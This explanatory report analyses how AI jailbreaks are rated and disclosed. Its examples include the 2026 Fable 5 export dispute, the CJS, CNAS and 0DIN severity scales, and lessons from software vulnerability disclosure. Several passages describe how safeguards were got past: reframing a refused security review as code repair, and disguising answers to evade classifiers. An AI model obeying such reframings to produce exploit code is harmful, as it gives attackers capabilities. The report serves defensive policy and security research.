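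Other organisations might have called the Fable 5 jailbreak universal. CNAS rates how many requests a jailbreak works on separately from how long a task it can sustain, so failing on long tasks would not disqualify it. OpenAI also seems to use a wider definition, since it reports that some of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 could complete long tasks, which suggests that others could not. However, UK AISI hasn't published how many different requests the Fable 5 jailbreak worked on, and did not use the word "universal" in its findings on that model.

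Anthropic has a fair argument for its definition in cybersecurity. A serious attack takes many steps, and a model that answers questions about hacking is less dangerous than one that does the hacking. The company also published it before the government order, so it didn't invent the definition for the dispute. But a skilled attacker can carry out the steps personally and use the model for advice, and Anthropic's statement could easily lead a reader to think that nobody had broken Fable 5's safeguards. The statement also covered only the results so far. UK AISI hadn't finished its work, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

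### What developers did with the findings

The clearest record of a test leading to a better design is in Anthropic's January 2026 announcement. Its earlier system checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it by disguising answers to look harmless on their own. Several successful entrants in the 2025 demo used such disguises. Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, which more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers. Because the new classifier needed 50% more computing power, Anthropic then adopted a two-step design that needs less. The company attributes the discovery of the weakness to "additional adversarial testing" and doesn't credit the demo specifically, so it is uncertain how much the bounty contributed.

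Anthropic also measured the jailbreak tax on such attacks. With some jailbreaks, the model's score on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from 74% to 32%. The drop varied a lot between techniques, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of tasks on known software flaws with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though the 0% applies only to that attack. OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

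Outside testers can't always verify fixes. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't confirm whether the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. The collaboration had gone more smoothly in 2025, when OpenAI met UK AISI's testers about once a week before releasing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. UK AISI made more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes.

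These improvements came from government testers and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI has said its biology bounty is meant to help it learn about universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, but it doesn't appear to have published any fix that came from a bounty.

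## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and restored it on 1 July. Officials believed the jailbreak exposed the full hacking ability of the company's strongest model, while Anthropic believed it exposed only abilities that several weaker models already had. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and several organisations have since proposed one.

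### The order and the two accounts of it

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular product now needs an export licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. SOFX's *Fable 5 jailbreak dispute triggers first U.S. export ban* calls the letter the first known use of US export controls on a deployed commercial AI model, as opposed to chips.

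David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave access to the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who said much the same, and reports that five other companies had also found a workaround. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats another official's remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

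Anthropic's side disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

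Officials were angry about Anthropic's behaviour as well as worried about the jailbreak. An official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" and a loss of trust. A severity scale could have settled how dangerous the technique was, but it couldn't have repaired a relationship that broke down over a few phone calls. A scale therefore might not have kept Fable 5 online, though Anthropic and outside analysts both concluded that the industry needed one.

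### What the researchers had shown

Amazon didn't publish its researchers' paper. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer, who received a copy from Anthropic and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

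Moussouris doesn't regard this as a bypass, because defenders routinely find, fix and test flaws. However, Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. They may be describing the same output, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw. An attacker could use such a script as a starting point.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Dozens of security professionals made the same point in an open letter calling on the government to "Free Fable". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also pointed out that OpenAI's Daybreak,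 which offers similar abilities, faced no restrictions.

This evidence is strong on what the technique produced but weaker on what it could have produced, because known and planted flaws are easy to find. Mythos is dangerous because it can find flaws that other models miss, and only a test on such a flaw would show whether the technique unlocked that ability. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its post. It says the technique reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests, which is plausible because a more dangerous request would look more suspicious to the classifier. According to IAPP, officials thought they had "proof" of a threat, but they were relying on the same easy flaws, so their conclusion was even less secure than Anthropic's.

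Moussouris's account also has limits. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose who saw the paper, and she believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read it.

### The fix and the end of the controls

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

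The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders. The safety benefit to the public is hard to see. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker could still get those flaws from Anthropic, possibly in the same conversation. The new classifier makes more sense as a way to satisfy the government, or as a precaution in case the technique would have worked on something harder.

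Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw his letter to the company. In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

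The government hasn't published a test that other developers could use to predict when they would face the same treatment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Anthropic's four axes

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme that gives trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. A few days later Anthropic published an early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

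**Capability gain** is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 means that the model produces work at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak that scores 0 is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other qualities.

**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero. Anthropic says breadth matters because an attacker can repeat a general technique against many victims, and because a general technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several.

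**Ease of weaponization** describes how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that succeeds on the first or second try with one prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Only skill with language models counts here. Hacking skill falls under capability gain, so a jailbreak can be easy for anyone to use and still give hackers no new capability.

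**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places techniques that testers could find with standard effort between public and secret ones. One of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. An example of a CJS-0 is getting the model to produce an SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a website's database) that already appears in common tutorials.

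Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores fits that description if each point on an axis multiplies the danger by a fixed factor, because adding points then multiplies the factors, as with logarithms. A score of zero multiplies the danger by one, so a jailbreak with no breadth keeps whatever it scores on the other axes. Capability gain needs its special rule because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless, however many people have it.

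Simple addition also makes a point on one axis worth as much as a point on another. A secret technique that scores 4 for capability gain can tie with a slightly less secret one that scores 3. Anthropic offers no evidence that the axes matter equally, and they probably don't.

Once the scores have produced a level, reviewers can raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising it: a single output that is alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix; or one that becomes much worse in combination with other open findings. The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result, but the developer can still argue for lower scores.

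On this scale, the dispute over the Amazon technique would be about capability gain. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If, as Sacks claimed, it opened up the full abilities of Mythos, the capability gain would be at or near 4. The scale can't settle who was right, but it would have reduced a long quarrel about guardrails and good faith to whether weaker models could do the same work, which a few days of testing on harder code could have answered. The rating of a public jailbreak can depend on the same question. SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's view that Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 gave no meaningful help with high-risk activities. If so, it would be CJS-0 despite a full score for discoverability.

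### A baseline that moves

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could. The same finding today would count as zero capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

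*Log4shell*, a paper on the Log4Shell software flaw's consequences for web security, notes that the flaw received 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. That score describes what the flaw does to an unprotected machine, and it doesn't fall when defenders learn to look for it.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how to respond to a jailbreak now, but it means that a CJS level needs a date. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If she was right, a jailbreak that deserved a CJS-3 in June might deserve a CJS-0 by the following spring, even if nobody had fixed it.

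Anthropic's baseline includes other AI models, but it isn't clear whether it includes jailbroken ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, has the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If an attacker's existing tools include a cheaply jailbroken Grok, then poor safeguards at one company lower the official severity of jailbreaks at all the others. This accurately describes the added danger, but it would also let each developer point to the competitor with the weakest safeguards. A series of small gains over the baseline could also add up to a large one without any single jailbreak scoring high.

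### Why posting raises the score

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak's discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum if a trusted reporter who has kept it confidential posts it on X. This raises the total score and may move the jailbreak to a higher level, even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

Giving a jailbreak a lower score while it is private is right as a measure of present danger. A prompt known only to one honest person and one developer won't hurt anybody, while any casual user who sees the same prompt on a popular account can use it. The scoring becomes awkward when developers use it to decide what to fix, as Anthropic proposes to do. Anthropic says it will start work on preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. A finder who reports quietly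 gets a lower score, and so perhaps a slower response, than one who posts publicly. But a fix is most useful while the technique is still private, because it can arrive before anyone has copied it.

Developers could avoid this by recording two severity levels for each private report, one for the danger now and one for the danger if the technique leaked. They would use the second to set the deadline for a fix, while the first would be more useful for deciding whether to take the model offline in the meantime.

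The zero also depends on nobody else having the technique. Anthropic gives the lowest score to a technique that takes months of specialist work, that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, or both. It gives the highest to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. A simple trick that a single trusted reporter keeps confidential fits both descriptions. The Amazon technique may have been such a case, since it amounted to little more than asking for ordinary repairs, and Fox Business reported that five other companies had found a workaround. Confidentiality offers little protection when many people would try the same thing within a week of launch. Reviewers concerned about rediscovery should score how hard the technique is to find and ignore how discreet the reporter is.

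"Trusted" also needs a definition. Amazon and FAR.AI presumably qualify, but a pseudonymous hobbyist who sends a detailed report and promises to keep quiet may not. The hobbyist's finding would then receive a higher severity score than an identical one from a trusted reporter, which might help the hobbyist if a higher score brings a quicker reply.

Finally, Anthropic rates capability gain mainly by whether a jailbreak's output would help people who already know how to hack, "not only novices". Mitchell thinks a technique can also count as severe under the framework if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. A prompt that lets ten thousand beginners do what a competent criminal can already do could lead to many more attacks without advancing the state of the art in hacking. On a strict reading, its full marks for discoverability and ease of use would have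 to make up for a low capability score, and if that score were zero, they wouldn't count at all.

### Other scales

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Hayum would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how far it has spread. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for one question, lasts through a conversation or holds up while the model carries out a long task by itself. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would rank in the middle on depth, since it worked on single questions and sometimes on several steps in a row, but not reliably on long tasks. Anthropic's severity scale has axes close to the other three criteria but no separate one for depth, so a reviewer has to count it under breadth or capability gain.

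Hayum doesn't assign points. He wants the US government to assess how serious a jailbreak is and match its response to the result. The responses range from patching the jailbreak, through wider changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off access. Hayum's categories cover every kind of dangerous content, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

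0DIN, the bounty scheme that buys jailbreaks of many companies' models, uses a formula. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 is

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

where BV is the share of vendors whose models are vulnerable, BM is the share of models, RT is the share of forbidden subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and FD is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects three vendors out of five and seven models out of ten, adapts to two subjects out of three, and has 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95.

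The formula has no term for how dangerous a jailbreak is. A perfect universal jailbreak that worked only on the world's most capable model would score 6.65 if that model were one of ten in the test set and the only one from its vendor. That is less than the mediocre technique in 0DIN's example. A trick that worked on every model but only for a single subject would score 7.0. This scoring is reasonable for a company that sells protection to businesses using many different models, since a widespread weakness affects more of its customers, but it would rank jailbreaks almost backwards for a government worried about one powerful model.

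| What reviewers consider | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the model provides | Capability gain | Unlocks | No term |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability, 30% |
| Length of task the jailbreak survives | No separate axis | Depth | No term |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | No term |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | No term |
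| Quality of the output | Part of capability gain | No separate axis | Fidelity, 30% |
| Other models affected | No axis | Part of the process, but not an axis | Vendors and models, 40% |

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's. A system that used only those three would grade a jailbreak the same before and after somebody posted it. That would remove the odd incentive in Anthropic's draft, but also the penalty for publishing.

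A shared industry scale would make it harder for two developers to describe the same technique in incompatible terms, as they can now with the word "universal". The companies whose models people jailbreak would still do the grading, because they are the Forum's members.

### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers "contest severity" comes from experience with private reports, where the developer has the final word. Under Anthropic's scale, a finder whose report is rated CJS-1 can ask for the four scores and dispute one of them, which is easier than disputing a general impression, but the finder still has nobody to appeal to.

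Capability gain is the part of the scoring most open to self-interest. To show that a jailbreak adds nothing, a developer has to choose which other tools to compare it with, which tasks to run and how good an answer must be to count as equivalent. Even honest choices can favour the company. In June, Anthropic chose the models, ran the comparison itself and announced the result while its newest product was off the market. The open letter's signatories reached a similar conclusion about other models, which makes Anthropic's result more credible, though most signatories hadn't read the paper.

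Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article, warns that a framework owned by the companies it applies to will face the same doubts as software vendors that score their own flaws. The author would rather see the work move to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP has been developing AIVSS, its own scoring system for AI flaws, with founding members from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and others. The author, also a founding member, admits the bias.

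Government graders wouldn't be neutral either. The officials who judged the Amazon technique had an interest in showing that a new executive order on AI had force. Fox Business's sources say the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. If officials overstate a jailbreak's severity, the public may lose a useful product, but if they understate it, they may share the blame for an attack. Officials will therefore tend to grade high, while developers grade low.

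A better arrangement would separate the testing from the decision. CAISI or UK AISI could rerun a reported technique on a standard set of tasks, some easy and some that only the strongest models can do, and publish the four scores without the prompt. The developer and the government would then debate the response using the same scores. FAR.AI has shown that outsiders can run comparable tests on several companies' models. However, its leaderboard grades models by the cost of breaking them, so customers can use it to spot weak safeguards, but it can't be used to grade a particular report. FAR.AI published the leaderboard alongside a proposed minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use.

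### Jailbreaks for biological weapons

None of this helps much with biology, where the possible harm is worse. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their biology criteria secret even from bounty entrants, and Anthropic's published scale covers only cybersecurity.

Some of that secrecy is unavoidable. In cybersecurity, a reviewer can measure capability gain by testing which other models find the flaw in the same code, and publishing the comparison does little harm. In biology, the reviewer would have to list which steps of making a weapon can be learned from textbooks and which can't, and that list would help an attacker. Checking a model's answer is also much slower in biology because it requires an expert's opinion or a laboratory.

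Anthropic's emphasis on experts also fits biology badly. Much of the sustained help that OpenAI and Anthropic want to block would be explaining to a non-expert what a trained scientist already knows, and a scale that gave less weight to helping novices would underrate it. The moving baseline would work differently in biology too, because an answer doesn't become harmless just by becoming public. Log4Shell becomes less dangerous as companies install the patch, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen in a few weeks.

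Developers could still publish the names of the axes, the general meaning of each level and how many reports they placed at each level. They could restrict the biological detail to a few cleared reviewers, including somebody from outside the company. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had ever given its own model a high grade, which they can't now.

### The record of software severity scores

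Anthropic cites CVSS as the kind of agreed standard that AI lacks. CVSS scores the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10, and vendors, customers and regulators have used it as a common language for nearly two decades. But Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was about as good as choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws. It now uses SSVC, a decision framework that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

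CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be but doesn't account for how likely anyone is to exploit it. A second system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features, many from security firms that watch for attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that follow EPSS can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work.

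Anthropic's severity scale includes discoverability and ease of weaponization, which are both rough guides to how likely a jailbreak is to cause trouble. CVSS base scores don't consider whether an exploit is circulating. But neither of Anthropic's axes measures actual use. A jailbreak could be public and easy to weaponize but attract nobody, or be obscure but already in the hands of a criminal group. Anthropic does list active use against power grids or banks as one characteristic of the most severe class, but a jailbreak used that way is already causing a disaster.

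A jailbreak equivalent of EPSS would need data on which techniques people are trying, how often and with what success. Security firms can observe software attacks from outside, and several of them supply data to EPSS, but for hosted models only the developer has that data. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and could in principle count the accounts that used a particular prompt last week. An estimate of likely use would therefore depend on the developer even more than a severity score does.

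CVSS also leaves out where the flawed software is running, and a scale for jailbreaks has the same gap. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one technique used on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent with free access to a company's live systems. The technique would get the same score in both cases, but the two companies face very different risks. Software customers were supposed to adjust CVSS scores to their own circumstances, and most never did. Businesses that build on Claude or GPT would have to make the same adjustment, and they know less about the underlying model than a system administrator usually knows about a server.

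A severity scale doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, finding one isn't enough reason to withdraw a model, and officials need a way to tell the serious ones from the rest. Even a crude scale would have required someone to write down, on the afternoon of 12 June, what the Amazon technique allowed an attacker to do that they couldn't do the day before.

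## How jailbreak disclosure differs from software vulnerability disclosure

AI developers borrowed severity scores, bounties, embargoes and safe harbours from software security. Most of the arguments about how long a finder should keep a flaw secret also come from that field. Software disclosure rules assume that a vendor can fix a flaw permanently and that the people at risk can install the fix. Neither assumption fully holds for jailbreaks, so a rule that suits software can require too much secrecy about a jailbreak in one respect and too little in another.

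### Full and coordinated disclosure

In the 1990s, researchers who reported a flaw privately often found that the vendor did nothing. Some began publishing everything they knew on open mailing lists, sometimes with working attack code, a practice called full disclosure. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that customers deserved a chance to protect themselves, and that vendors acted only after public embarrassment. Vendors replied that publishing let people exploit flaws they could never have found themselves. People who post jailbreaks on X and the developers who object are now having the same argument.

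Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call hard-won. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports from finders, worked out fixes with vendors, arranged embargoes and published advisories afterwards. Because the centre also has the report, a vendor can't bury it. Governments later made parts of the practice compulsory. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

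Software also has a shared catalogue of flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the US non-profit MITRE manages. Since 1999 it has numbered publicly known flaws so that vendors, customers and security scanners can use the same number for the same flaw. Other lists record which products have the flaw, what kind of mistake caused it and how severe it is. Jailbreaks have no shared public catalogue like this, though 0DIN keeps its own.

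The last part of the compromise is the deadline. A finder reports privately and sets a date, customarily 90 days later, when they will publish whether or not the vendor has finished a fix.

### How often strangers find the same flaw

An embargo relies on nobody else finding the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Two studies measured how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the think tank RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and counted those that two different parties had reported.

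| Study | Flaws | Period | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's private stock | 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | One year | 5.76% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | All products studied | Varies by product | 12.7% |

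RAND estimated that software exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before their flaws became public, and that someone else had a 0.87% chance of discovering a given flaw within 90 days. CyberScoop pointed out that finders customarily give vendors the same 90 days. A vendor that used all of them therefore ran little risk of a second discovery.

Rediscovery looks much worse in the data from Herr and colleagues. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. More than 13% of all Android flaws had a second finder within a month. These figures are from the corrected paper. The first version counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person. After the researchers rechecked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell a little.

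Most of the gap probably comes from who was looking. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who write exploits for private use search in different places and use different techniques than people who report flaws to vendors. Bounty hunters focus on the same popular products and often use similar tools. Also, once a flaw is patched, later finders have nothing left to report, so some of the clustering in the first month may only reflect quick repairs.

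Both studies also count a rediscovery only if the second finder goes public. They miss criminals and intelligence agencies that find the same flaw and keep quiet, so the true rates are probably higher. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point about RAND's data and notes that the sample is small and possibly unusual.

Rediscovery also determines whether looking for flaws does any good. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early attempt to answer that with data, starts from the possibility that nobody else would have found a flaw, in which case publishing it gives attackers something they would never have had. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, is more encouraging. It used the chance of rediscovery to estimate how hard each flaw was to find, and concluded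 that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic is the finder when it reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, as it now often does. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 16 November 2026) cut most of the disclosure periods the company allows.

| Step | Before | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
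|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if nobody answers | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's reason is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be rediscovered by someone using another, which the company says it is seeing more often as models improve. It also argues that vendors can work faster now that models help write the fixes. Anthropic gives no rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't compare its experience with the 2017 studies.

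Willison (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a patch for public discussion and saw probes for the flaw on a live website about ten minutes later. Apparently somebody's software was monitoring the repository. Even a hint that a flaw exists may now be enough for an AI agent to find it.

Shorter deadlines are hard on the people who write the fixes, many of them volunteers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something he had to look at. CVE numbers used to arrive in two or three days and now take three or four weeks, nearly all of a 30-day deadline. Anthropic says it will send a patch with each report where it can and agree on a pace before sending a project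 many findings. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

Anthropic sets itself no disclosure deadline, and people who find flaws in its systems must wait for its written permission to publish. If the chance that someone else will find the same flaw makes 90 days too long to give an unpaid maintainer, it is also too long to give a company with Anthropic's staff.

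### The PHP flaws of 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had the year's most public embargo. The worse of the two flaws involved, CVE-2026-109618, let attackers run code on a web server without an account. PHP limits how much memory each request can use. When a request exceeded the limit, PHP immediately abandoned what it was doing, which could leave half-built data in memory that a later step would treat as complete.

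An outside audit found the problem in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, nobody knew then how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix would either have broken existing programs or required changes to so many third-party extensions that the work "seemed impossible to coordinate". The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

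A researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaws on 11 August 2026, and the firm had a working exploit. Another firm, Wiz, found one of the flaws on 19 August with the help of several AI models and reported it on 24 August. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. At least four teams had therefore found one or more of the flaws before the fix came out, which is very different from RAND's experience.

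The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, says that fixing the flaws became its security staff's top priority on 11 August. According to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduces, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports only on 21 September, four weeks after Wiz sent them. The Foundation had just warned other projects, in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), not to go silent on people who report flaws, because silence produces "frustrated reporters who eventually publish on their own".

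The embargo held until the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the two CVE numbers spread on social media with the wrong release time and an inflated severity score. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

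A few hours before that release, Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, shipped the fix to its own users. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance. Anyone could now study the fix to find the flaw while other users were still waiting for the patch. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thought the reports were unconvincing.

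Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts from 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and mass activity soon after the release. Either somebody inside the embargo had talked or somebody outside had found the flaw. The early attempts seem to have failed. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, dated 23 October, reports that dozens of experts said none had worked. Five days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had got into 24 firewalls. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that the world had largely escaped a wave of mass website hacks.

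Ten weeks of secrecy probably made that outcome possible. Under a strict 30-day deadline, Wiz would have published on 23 September, two days after PHP acknowledged its reports and four weeks before there was a patch. A rewrite of a language's memory handling doesn't clearly fall under either of Anthropic's exceptions. But the embargo was close to failing by the time it ended, and might not have lasted the full 90 days, which ended on 22 November for Wiz's report.

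The leak did damage of its own by releasing just enough information to cause panic. The most widely repeated emergency advice was to switch off a setting that, Daubois writes, related only to the second flaw. None of the write-ups he had read mentioned the temporary measure listed first in the official advisory. Website owners who acted on the rumours may have wrongly thought they were safe.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

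Supporters of full disclosure said that vendors fix the flaws the public knows about, and there is evidence for this. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a software vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is one of the better arguments for deadlines, which threaten vendors with disclosure but give them time to act first.

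The PHP flaw fits this pattern. The security team knew about it for two years but had no deadline and did not ship a fix. Once someone had a working exploit, the team finished the fix in about ten weeks. The exploit mattered as much as any deadline because it settled whether the flaw was serious.

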